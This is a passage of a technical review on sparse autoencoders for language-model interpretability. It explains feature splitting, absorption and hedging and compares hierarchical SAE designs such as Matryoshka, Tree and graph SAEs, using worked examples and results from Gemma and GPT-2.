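The pair latent lowers the loss by about 0.11 whenever the pair occurs and raises it by 0.81 whenever chess notation occurs, so it lowers the average loss if the pair is at least 7.6 times as common as chess notation. An ordinary encoder can implement the pair latent. The latent for "the" subtracts the strength of "mathematics" from the strength of "the", and the pair latent adds the two strengths and subtracts 1, so only one latent is active at a time. The latent for "the" therefore does not activate on "the" in mathematics, which is an example of feature absorption.

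In this example, a fourth latent would make room for chess. In real activations, though, features vary in strength, and the extra latent might go to the same pair in a different proportion, or to another common pair. Reducing the penalty also helps only to a degree. At λ = 0.05 the pair has to be about 33 times as common as chess notation, and some words and subjects are far more than 33 times as common as others. A very light penalty would also remove the pressure towards short descriptions that makes an SAE useful. Another proposal is to penalise latents for overlapping, but if the network packs similar features close together, as Bricken and colleagues suggest, such a penalty would push the SAE away from the correct latents.

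A deeper problem with the idea of an unlimited dictionary is that the standard training objective doesn't guarantee that ever wider dictionaries approach the network's own features. An SAE with enough latents could have one pointing at each activation in its training data, which would make the dictionary a copy of the data. Each activation would then need only one latent, and no exact description could have a smaller penalty, because the length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths. The encoder limits this somewhat, since a single latent can't isolate an activation that others surround. But if all the activations have the same length, they lie on a sphere, and a flat boundary can separate any one of them from the rest.

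A more practical defence is that too much splitting is better than too little. A researcher can still trace a computation through a feature that the SAE has split into pieces, but a latent that mixes unrelated features is hard to use. This is reasonable advice for tracing computations, but it doesn't support counting the pieces as separate features.

### Splits where no finer features exist

The argument about combinations shows that the penalty could cause splitting. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tested the simpler possibility that an SAE splits a feature that has no parts and doesn't combine with anything. They generated points in two equally likely clusters, each a Gaussian that spreads evenly in every direction. The only thing to discover about a point is its cluster, so the ideal dictionary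 would seem to need two latents.

In the version that Shi and colleagues describe, the points have 100 dimensions, and a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents at every tested penalty weight up to about 7. Makelov and colleagues report that, with enough latents, such a construction exists for any penalty weight. More data would not change this, because the construction doesn't depend on the sample.

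The likely reason is the scatter within each cluster. Two latents can produce only combinations of two directions, so nearly all of the scatter remains as reconstruction error. A thousand random directions can each account for a little of it, and the gain in accuracy outweighs the extra penalty even though the scatter has no pattern.

Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The name that appears only once can come first or second, so its position is a property with two values. They built a reference dictionary from labelled examples by averaging the activations for each value and subtracting the overall mean. One vector per value was enough to control how the model used position. More than 80% of the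 time, swapping one position vector for the other in the parts of the network they tested gave the same next word as substituting the activation from a matching sentence with the other word order.

In one attention head, a component that copies information from earlier words, the SAEs had at least ten latents for position instead of two. Each fired on a small group of sentences with the same name order. The groups barely overlapped, and the researchers couldn't find a clear description for any of them. SAEs trained from different random starting points or on different sentences produced position latents that were more alike than chance would predict, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. But this similarity doesn't show that the latents are features of the network, because the training objective may favour similar splits each time.

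Wider dictionaries also left other features missing. The same head also represents the repeated name ("John" in the example), and the data had 216 names. Makelov and colleagues tried a wide range of training settings, with up to 8,192 latents, but never found recognisable latents for more than 22 of the repeated names. They often found one for every name in the other role ("Mary"). The vectors for the repeated names were slightly shorter, and when the researchers artificially weakened the "Mary" vectors, more latents for repeated names appeared. A wider SAE can therefore split the features it already has before it finds the missing ones.

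A dictionary can have the right number of latents and still not give each feature its own latent. Makelov and colleagues describe a hypothetical dictionary with 216 latents for 216 names. Each latent would stand for a pair of names and each name would belong to two pairs, so no latent would stand for a single name. They thought their trained SAEs were closer to this arrangement, with latents for small overlapping groups of names, than to the alternatives they considered.

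The two-cluster result shows that splitting can occur when there are no finer features to find, so narrower latents in a wider dictionary are not in themselves evidence of such features. It is unclear how often this happens in SAEs for large language models. The SAEs in the GPT-2 experiment learned from 20,000 sentences built on a few patterns and typically had 1,024 latents, about twice the number of entries in the reference dictionary, so they had more latents than they needed. A dictionary for Claude, by contrast, has to cover text of every kind and has far too few latents. Makelov and colleagues also studied only one model and one task. They point out that the SAE hasn't necessarily failed, because the two-valued position may not belong to the best sparse description of the activations.

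Unlike the position latents, the base64 latents can each be described by a rule, and the researchers had to discover the one about ASCII text. That makes random scatter an unlikely explanation, but the latents could still combine "base64" with a more general feature for encoded text. To find out, researchers would have to change the split latents one at a time and see whether the network uses them differently. Shi and colleagues found no study that had established separate roles for the position latents in GPT-2.

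## Feature absorption and the gaps it leaves in general features

In a wider dictionary, narrower latents sometimes replace a broad one. In other cases, the broad latent remains but stops firing on some of the inputs it appears to describe, because a more specific latent represents its direction on those inputs instead. Chanin and colleagues named this *feature absorption*. In their main example, a latent fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", which has its own latent.

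### Moving the parent's direction into the child's latent

Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ the direction for "is the word 'short'". Suppose w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, each feature is either absent or present at strength 1, and the second feature occurs only with the first. The activation is then 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. Let p₁₀ be the probability that the first feature occurs alone and p₁₁ the probability that both occur.

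Ideally, an SAE would have one latent that reads and adds w₁ and another that does the same for w₂. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of dictionaries that depart from this one by an amount δ between 0 and 1:

encoder rows: u₁ = w₁ − δw₂ and u₂ = w₂

decoder directions: d₁ = w₁ and d₂ = w₂ + δw₁

When only the parent is present, the first latent has the value 1, the second has the value 0, and the decoder returns w₁. When both features are present, the latents have the values 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder returns

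(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

The reconstruction is therefore exact for every δ. The sparsity penalty, before multiplying by its weight λ, is 1 for the parent alone and 2 − δ for the pair, so on average it is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

With p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, it falls from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.25 at δ = 1. At δ = 1, the general latent doesn't fire on "short", and the specific latent supplies both directions.

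In this family d₂ is longer than one, but SAEs usually keep every decoder direction at length one. If we shorten d₂ to length one, the second latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to compensate. The penalty for the pair is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1, and the average penalty at δ = 1 is 0.271. The saving is smaller, but the penalty still falls with every increase in δ.

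Shi and colleagues point out that this comparison covers only one family of dictionaries, so it doesn't prove that the best dictionary overall would show absorption. It also assumes perpendicular directions, fixed strengths and an SAE without biases. But because the two directions are perpendicular, superposition can't be the cause of the gap in the general latent.

The strict hierarchy also matters, because if the child sometimes occurs alone, the dictionary returns w₂ + δw₁ when the activation is only w₂, a squared error of δ². For small δ, this error is much smaller than the saving, which is proportional to δ, so some absorption still lowers the loss.

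### Absorption in trained toy models

Chanin and colleagues tested whether training leads to such dictionaries. They placed four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, one present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made the second feature occur only with the first, keeping the second's overall frequency at 5%, which gives the probabilities used above. The first latent now fired only when the second feature was absent, and the second latent's decoder direction combined both features. The latents for the other two features were still correct.

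When the parent's strength varied a little from input to input, absorption became partial. With both features at strength 1, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general one at only 0.22. At a parent strength of 0.9, the general latent dropped to 0.12, and at 0.75 it was off. These values would be explained if the specific latent adds a fixed amount of the parent's direction, about 0.78, and the general latent supplies any remainder. In that case, the general latent's value is a poor measure of how strongly the parent is present.

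Absorption was also partial when the child appeared without the parent in 5% of its occurrences. The general latent fired at 1.00 on the parent alone and at 0.67 when the parent and child appeared together. The same pattern appeared in a model of 12 features that replaced the penalty with a fixed budget averaging two active latents per input, because describing a pair with one latent leaves room in the budget for something else.

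Making the encoder and decoder share their weights removes absorption in toy models of this kind. Absorption requires the two to differ, because the general latent has to subtract the child's direction in the encoder but not in the decoder. With ten features in nine dimensions, however, shared weights recovered the correct directions but no longer reconstructed the activations exactly. It is unclear from results on so few features whether this would work in a language model.

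### The missing word in Gemma-2-2B

The example with "short" comes from layer 3 of Google's Gemma-2-2B and a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Chanin and colleagues prompted the model with a few words, each followed by its first letter, and then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They examined the activation at the new word. One latent identified words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", even though the model could output the letter and a probe on the same activation could detect it.

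A second latent, which responded to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's. But on "short" it fired about five times as strongly as the general latent usually did on S words, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

To find out whether the model used this contribution, the researchers removed one latent at a time and measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the wrong letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. This could have happened because the model needed to know which word it was spelling. To check this, they took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent and repeated the ablation on what was left,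 and the large effect disappeared.

The two ablations together are good evidence that the model used the S direction for "short" as well. A researcher who relied on the general latent would wrongly conclude that the feature was absent from this word. However, the test covers one latent in one dictionary, and the probe's direction is only an estimate of the direction the model uses.

### How often absorption occurs

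Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption for every letter in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They first found each letter's latents with the k-sparse probing test for splitting, so that separate latents for capital and lower-case letters wouldn't count as a failure. They then collected tokens that an ordinary probe classified correctly but on which none of those latents fired. For each token, they used ablation to estimate which latent the model's answer depended on most. They counted a case of absorption if that latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of cases divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

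Shi and colleagues reported that mean absorption rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. At a rate of 0.35, the latents for a letter don't fire on roughly a third of the tokens where the probe detects it, and on each of these tokens a single other latent clearly contributes most to identifying the letter. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in smaller sets of SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

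The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases. They report that any effect threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 would work about as well as 1.0, and that absorbing latents typically had a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, well above the cut-off. They think the rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out cases where the general latent fires weakly or several latents share the parent's direction. That is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody has reported how often the metric counts a case wrongly.

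The rates also apply only to spelling and only to the model's first 18 layers. By about the eighteenth layer, the model has moved information about the letter to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the original word has little effect. Spelling may also be unusually prone to absorption. A word's first letter never changes, so the hierarchy is strict, and common words often have their own latents, which can absorb the general feature. It is unknown how often a "dog" latent absorbs the "animal" feature in the same way.

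### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Shrinking the dictionary reduces absorption but worsens another error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging*. When an SAE has room for only one of two correlated features, its latent points mostly along one but mixes in part of the other. They call this mixing *feature hedging*.

They trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent feature present on 25% of inputs and a child feature present on a fifth of those. The latent's component along the child was about a quarter of its component along the parent, because this ratio nearly minimizes the reconstruction error. A latent that points exactly along the parent misses the child on 5% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.050. Tilting the latent 13 degrees towards the child makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the parent is alone and considerably better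 when both are present. This reduces the average error to 0.038, the lowest possible with one latent, and gives a component ratio of 0.24.

The values of the latents in these cases, ignoring the shrinkage that the penalty causes, are as follows.

| Dictionary | Parent alone | Parent and child |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | general 1 | general 1, specific 1 |
| Full absorption | general 1 | specific 1.41 |
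| Hedging with a single latent | general 0.97 | general 1.20 |

When the child feature is present, the general latent stops firing under absorption but fires more strongly under hedging. If two features tend to exclude each other, hedging gives the latent a negative component of the missing one. A heavier sparsity penalty doesn't prevent hedging between a parent and child, because mixing in the child never makes the latent fire on additional inputs. Sharing weights between the encoder and decoder doesn't prevent hedging either, because hedging changes both in the same way.

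To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent had contained part of a feature, its decoder direction should move away from that feature once the feature had its own latent. Absorption would change the old latent's encoder but not its decoder direction. At every width tested on Gemma-2-2B, from 128 to 65,536 latents, the old decoder directions moved more along the new ones than along random directions. The movement was much larger at 4,096 latents and below, but it didn't reach zero even at the largest width.

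In a separate test they added a single latent, which came to respond to web-page code that loads style sheets. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. This is consistent with the old latent being a general one that had carried part of a more specific feature.

Whether a merged latent is an error depends on how the network represents the features. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the network kept only the joint direction of two features that always occurred together. An SAE with one latent for that direction would describe the network correctly, even though it would miss a feature on the experimenter's list. Shi and colleagues conclude that we need evidence about the network's own representation to tell whether the SAE merged the features or the network did.

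*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and Jiao, 2026) uses "absorption" in a second sense, for when a parent feature and its children, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", merge into one shared direction. Suppose that k children are active at once, that each active latent adds λ to the loss, and that leaving out what is particular to a child adds a squared error of α². Separate latents then add kλ, and one shared latent adds λ + kα². The shared latent gives a lower loss when λ > α²k/(k − 1), the boundary derived in the paper. With three children and α = 0.5, the threshold is λ = 0.375. In this case the general feature survives and the specific ones disappear, so rates of "absorption" from papers that use different definitions aren't comparable.

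### The number of active latents

An SAE's L0, like its width, can cause it to mix features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) varied L0 in toy models where the researchers knew how many features were active on an average input. In one model, five features were each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2, and the first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started an SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first.

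A larger model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. When limited to an L0 of 5, the correct dictionary had an average squared error of 4.88, while a trained dictionary of mixed latents had an error of 2.73. Researchers often compare SAEs by reconstruction at equal L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Every latent mixed features at an L0 of 5, and the SAE still mixed features at 18, though many latents were correct. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 during training led to the correct features, but starting too low and raising it didn't fully correct the latents.

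Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which the decoder directions overlap least on average. This value coincided with the true L0 in the toy models and with the best sparse probing performance in Gemma-2-2B. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

The idea of a correct L0 is harder to apply to a language model, because the correct value depends on how features are counted. A sentence about a spaniel has three active features if "animal", "dog" and "spaniel" each count, but one if only the most specific counts. The earlier results on spelling also make a single best value doubtful. In Gemma Scope, the letter latents were precise but missed many cases at low L0, while at high L0 they found more cases but also fired on the wrong letters. The best balance was at the lowest L0 for rare letters such as Z, and at an L0 of around 30 to 50 for some others.

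### Why nested latents are unstable

Dorrell's analysis of optimal dictionaries covers more cases of absorption than the two-feature derivation does. His condition that no latent may turn on only while another is active doesn't require perpendicular directions or fixed strengths.

Such a pair can't be optimal, because a small change to the dictionary would lower the penalty. Suppose a specific latent fires only when a general latent does, and let c be the cosine between their decoder directions. If we add a small multiple ε of the general direction to the specific one, and lower the general latent's value by ε times the specific latent's value, every reconstruction stays the same. The general latent is active whenever the specific one is, so its value won't become negative if ε is small enough. Rescaling the specific direction to length one raises the specific latent's value by a proportion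 of about εc. The penalty therefore falls by about ε(1 − c) per unit of the specific latent's value, which is a positive amount unless the two directions are identical.

Feature splitting avoids this instability by giving each specific case its own latent and having no latent for the general feature. Absorption keeps the general latent but narrows what it covers. In a dictionary with latents for "dog", "labrador" and "poodle", the "dog" latent becomes a latent for all other dogs, which makes the three mutually exclusive. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". Latents don't have to be completely exclusive to meet his condition, though. The partly absorbed pair in the toy model meets it because the specific latent sometimes fires while the general one is off.

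The same theory predicts hedging. If a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the network. Fitting nested features with this objective therefore produces absorption when the specific feature has its own latent and hedging when it doesn't.

Dorrell checked the condition in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. None of the about 14 million pairs formed from 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on code, so latents don't satisfy the condition automatically. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired every time a certain grammatical latent did.

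Dorrell acknowledges that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and that the theory lets the latent values vary freely, whereas a real encoder has to compute them. The theory covers the standard penalty but not designs such as TopK, for which the evidence of absorption is experimental.

### What a general label covers

Absorption is easy to miss when counting latents. In the four-feature toy model, the SAE had the correct number of latents, four. But one represented the parent without the child and another represented the two together, so neither the parent nor the child had its own latent.

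Researchers often label a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly. For the S latent, these all begin with S, so the label looks right and the examples don't reveal the missing words. The gap can be large for a general feature with many specific cases. Suppose that 10% of inputs mention an animal and that a dictionary has latents for enough species to cover four fifths of those inputs. Under complete absorption, the latent labelled "animal" fires on only 2% of inputs. A wider dictionary with latents for more species would reduce this share further, but the label would stay the same. The list of labels includes "animal", but no single latent fires on all animals, and the direction they share is spread over many latents.

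This also makes it hard to find parents and children by checking which latents fire together. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that earlier methods look for a latent that is active whenever another is, and argues that this is necessary but not sufficient for a parent and child, since a latent that fires very often will seem to be the parent of many unrelated ones. Absorption causes these methods to miss real pairs, because the general and specific latents that represent a parent and child may never fire on the same input.

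The gaps also affect interventions. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma gave for a token by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another. In the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this worked fairly well on average, but the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off a latent that wasn't firing has no effect, but the experiment doesn't show that absorption was the cause in each case. Chanin and colleagues also warn against relying on single latents to detect behaviour such as deception, where a missed case could be serious.

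To measure the missing part, Chanin and colleagues propose an alternative metric that adds up how much every active latent contributes along the parent's direction, including latents with more specific labels. This metric would work at every layer and could include partial absorption. It still requires a probe to supply the direction, so someone has to name the general property first. If nobody has named the property, a researcher has only the latent and its examples, with no independent list of the cases where it should have fired.

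## Autoencoders built to keep general and specific features

To reduce splitting and absorption, several designs published since 2025 change the loss or the encoder so that a dictionary keeps a latent for "animal" as well as one for "dog". Some only order the latents from general to specific, and others also record parent-child links between latents.

### A reconstruction loss for each prefix

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Its latents have a fixed order, and the researcher chooses a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last of which is the full width. The encoder computes all the latents once. The decoder then produces n reconstructions, the first from the first m₁ latents alone, the second from the first m₂, and so on up to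 the whole dictionary. The loss adds up their errors:

loss = ‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥₙ‖²

The shortest prefix has to describe every input with few latents, so it does best with latents that apply to many inputs. Later latents only have to supply what the earlier ones leave out, so they can be specific.

The same sum discourages absorption. In the earlier example, where w₁ stands for "starts with S" and w₂ for "short", suppose the first prefix contains the general latent but not the specific one. On "short", this prefix should return w₁. With absorption of degree δ, it returns (1 − δ)w₁ instead, and its squared error rises from 1 to 1 + δ². With the same probabilities as before, full absorption adds 0.05 to the average loss and reduces the penalty by only about 0.03λ, so it is worse than no absorption unless λ exceeds about 1.7. A little absorption still lowers the total loss, because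 for small δ the reduction in penalty is proportional to δ, while the extra error is proportional to δ². With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when δ is about 0.09.

This protection doesn't cover a parent and child that enter the dictionary at the same step. Every prefix that contains one also contains the other, so absorption carries no extra penalty. In the main experiment by Bussmann and colleagues, more than half of the latents enter at the last step.

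The first prefix is also a narrow dictionary, so hedging occurs there too. In the earlier hedging example, the best single latent tilted 13 degrees from the parent towards the child. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, adding a second latent in a longer prefix and weighting both losses equally reduces the best tilt to about 7 degrees, so the general latent still contains some of the child.

### Results in language models

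Bussmann and colleagues first looked at a small four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and still had one for female names without gaps like the one for "Lily". The example is hand-picked, but it shows the intended result clearly.

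The larger test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The comparison SAE was a BatchTopK model, which keeps the largest latent values across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. The results below are for an L0 of 40.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
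| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 70% | 72% |

The absorption test here also counts latents that fire too weakly, so these rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones for Gemma Scope. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, found a similar gap at layer 13, where the rate was 13% for a Matryoshka SAE and 51% for a standard one. Both results concern only spelling.

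Bussmann and colleagues also trained probes, each on a single latent, for 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a profession or a language. The Matryoshka SAE did better than BatchTopK at every L0. They also tested whether removing a few latents could erase one concept and leave others intact. In one version, they trained a classifier on data where profession and gender were correlated, then removed the latents for gender. The classifier's accuracy on professions improved more with the Matryoshka SAE than with any of the six other designs. The Matryoshka SAE was also the best at removing one class without affecting the rest.

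Training took about 50% longer, and the reconstructions were slightly less accurate. At larger L0s, Gemma predicted text about as well with these reconstructions in place of its own activations as it did with those from other SAEs. The researchers also tried weighting each loss in proportion to the number of latents it added. This improved Gemma's predictions but increased absorption, so the benefit depends on how much weight the short prefixes receive.

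Some public dictionaries now use nested training. SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs, includes Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the collection in which Chanin and colleagues measured absorption. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, training used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption, and some dictionaries have up to a million latents. Any count of general and specific latents in this collection therefore reflects a training method that favours having both.

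### Removing the parent before looking for the child

A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss but computes its latents in the usual way. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) instead change the encoder to use matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. It picks the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a set number of steps.

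The toy network from earlier represents an animal of no stated species as p, a dog as p + a and a cat as p + b. An article about wildlife that mentions one dog might have the activation 2p + a. If the dictionary lists p, a and b, the encoder picks p first, because their inner products with the activation are 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting 2p leaves a, which the encoder picks next.

Costa and colleagues call a dictionary *conditionally orthogonal* if directions at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, while directions at the same level may overlap. The entry for a dog then has to be the offset a, because p + a isn't perpendicular to p. They take this geometry from Park and colleagues, who found evidence for it in the last layer of language models after whitening.

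To test the design, Costa and colleagues generated data from an artificial tree and varied the overlap between siblings. Of the SAEs they tested, including one with nested training, only the matching-pursuit SAE reproduced both the overlap within levels and the separation between them.

Results in a language model were less favourable. *Tree SAE* compared several designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but more splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE. One possible reason is that the encoder picks the closest match, which may not be the most general one. If the dictionary in the example also contains a direction for whole dogs, (p + a)/√2, its inner product with 2p + a is 2.12, so the encoder picks "dog" before "animal".

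### Assigning each child a parent

Neither of these designs records which latents belong together, so researchers usually infer this afterwards from which ones fire together. That inference can be wrong. In an example from *Tree SAE*, a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", was weakly active whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" fired, so the usual test wrongly identified the political latent as a child of the time latent.

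The paper's second condition is that the parent's decoder direction must help rebuild the child concept. To check this, the researchers train a probe to detect when the child latent is active, then measure the cosine between the probe's direction and the decoder directions of the parent and child latents. The score is the smaller of the two cosines. For a dog in the toy network, the entries p and a each have a cosine of 0.71 with p + a, so the pair scores 0.71. The latent for time had a much lower cosine with the probe for the political words.

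A Tree SAE assigns each latent at most one parent and sets a child's value to zero whenever its parent is inactive. Like the Matryoshka design, it has a reconstruction loss for each level. During training, it moves dead child latents to parents that are often active or reconstruct poorly.

The paper's main test covered 100 parent latents in each SAE. For every proposed child, it checked whether the parent's and child's decoder directions were both among the five that best matched the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than Matryoshka, matching-pursuit or TopK SAEs. But the comparison favours Tree SAEs because their loss pushes parents and children towards meeting this condition. Firing together is even weaker evidence in a Tree SAE, since the encoder prevents a child from firing without its parent. The paper acknowledges that some pairs in its trees still fail the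 second condition and that the rigid structure leaves more latents dead.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* also builds in a hierarchy, by combining one SAE for general concepts with smaller SAEs for the details of each concept.

### Children with two parents

A goldfish is both a fish and a pet. If the directions for "fish" and "pet" are p and q, and g is what sets goldfish apart, the activation for a goldfish is p + q + g. In a tree that places "goldfish" only under "fish", the offset from its parent is q + g, so the goldfish latent may absorb the direction for "pet". Adding a second goldfish latent under "pet" would list one concept twice, and the count would depend on how many parents each concept has.

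Shen and colleagues designed the adaptive graph SAE for such cases. It gives each latent a set of parents, which can be empty, and chooses that set by comparing whole sets. All the parents in a set must be active on most inputs where the child is active, and together they must resemble the child's contribution more closely than smaller or alternative sets do. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. The method then retrains the dictionary using these links, moves absorbed content from children back to their parents, and recomputes the links, repeating these steps until little changes.

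In a toy model with 24 features, eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. The graph SAE recovered all 24 features and every set of parents. The Tree SAE found the right parent for only two of the eight features with one parent, and its design prevented it from finding the right parents for any of the eight with two. A standard SAE also recovered all 24 features, although it could not record their relations. The Matryoshka SAE recovered 19 features and the Tree SAE ten. Apparently, a design that imposes the wrong structure can recover fewer features than one that imposes none. However, the test suits the graph SAE well, because each child could occur only when all its parents did.

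In layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, 23% of the latents had at least one parent, and about a quarter of these had several. One example, a latent for "appellant" in accounts of lawsuits, had three parents, which responded to the language of appeals courts, forms of the word "appeal" and terms for the parties in a case. All three were active on 91% of the tokens where the child was active. When all three were active, the child was active 99% of the time, compared with at most 38% when any one of them was. Shen and colleagues chose this example because it was easy to read.

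They also had a language model judge the links from descriptions of the latents, without telling it which method had produced them. It accepted 77% of the links to a single parent and 75% of the links to several parents.

### The animal example under each design

The designs would describe the toy network differently. Suppose the inputs include dogs, cats and animals whose species isn't stated. Suppose also that each dictionary has three latents, and that the Matryoshka and Tree SAEs each have one of the three in their first level.

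| Design | Likely entries | Latents active on a dog | Link between "dog" and "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | p, p + a, p + b | 1 | None |
| Matryoshka SAE | Close to p, a, b | 2 | Order only |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | p, a, b, if training finds the intended list | 2 | None |
| Tree SAE | Close to p, a, b | 2 | One parent per child |
| Graph SAE | p, and offsets that keep some of p | 2 | Any number of parents |

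The standard SAE also has an entry along p, but under full absorption that entry fires only when the species is unstated. The graph SAE's entries for dogs and cats probably keep part of p, because a child entry has to resemble its parents. If the method moved all of p out of the "dog" latent, the remaining offset a would be perpendicular to "animal", and the two latents would fail the test that linked them.

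All five lists have three entries, so the count doesn't show how they differ. The number of latents active on a dog depends on the autoencoder's design, even though the network is the same each time.

### Levels that come from the training loss

Since these designs favour having several levels, finding levels in the dictionary is weak evidence that the network has them. For example, if the inputs are only dogs and cats, in equal numbers, a standard SAE can describe each input with one active latent, either p + a or p + b. Consider instead a Matryoshka SAE with three latents, one of them in the first prefix, and at most two active at once. The average error of the first prefix is 0.75 if its latent is p + a, but 0.5 if its latent points along p + (a + b)/2, the average of a dog and a cat. The other two latents then supply the difference between the species. Both SAEs reconstruct every activation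 exactly, though only the Matryoshka dictionary has a general level.

A general latent is still some evidence of a shared direction in the activations. If the network had no p, and dogs and cats were the perpendicular directions a and b, the first prefix would gain nothing from using the average, because the error would be 0.5 with either the average or one of the two directions. But words that appear in similar sentences can also share a direction, whether or not the network uses the category as a unit.

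Bussmann and colleagues argue that their latents may describe the model's representations better than standard ones, because the model predicts text about equally well from a less accurate reconstruction. This is a reasonable argument for the dictionary as a whole, but it provides little evidence about the levels, since the test uses all the latents together. Their results on models trained to play chess and Othello are less encouraging. Researchers know in advance which facts about the board such models should track, and Matryoshka SAEs recovered them no better than other designs. Bussmann and colleagues think the small size of the chess model partly explains a decline at high L0. It may also matter that many facts about a board don't form a hierarchy.

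Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, examined the hierarchies themselves in SAEs trained on visual data. Among other things, they required a parent to be less specific than its child, to be active whenever the child is, and to get stronger as its children do. The last requirement detects what they call soft absorption, in which a parent stays active but weakens as its child gets stronger. They found that the latents generally provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that both hard and soft absorption systematically damaged those hierarchies. These tests are useful for comparing dictionaries, but a dictionary could pass all of them even if the network never used the general feature.

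A more direct check is to look for a hierarchy in a dictionary trained without one. Shen and colleagues applied their search for parents to a standard SAE after training, then tested whether the links predicted activity on new text, whether each child added something to its parents, and whether the descriptions made sense. About 41% of the links passed all three tests, compared with 25% for a Matryoshka SAE and 70% for the graph SAE. Some parent-child relations therefore appear without any pressure from the loss. The Matryoshka SAE's low figure is hard to interpret because Shen and colleagues found its links by a different method, a scaled version of masked cosine similarity. *Tree SAE* reports that this kind of scaling made the method worse in tests on Tree SAEs. Two of the three tests also resemble the rules the graph SAE uses to choose its links.

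The same study gives a reason not to expect every latent to belong to a hierarchy. The graph SAE can leave latents unconnected, and in its final dictionary for Gemma, 65% of latents had neither a parent nor a child. This share depends on the thresholds.

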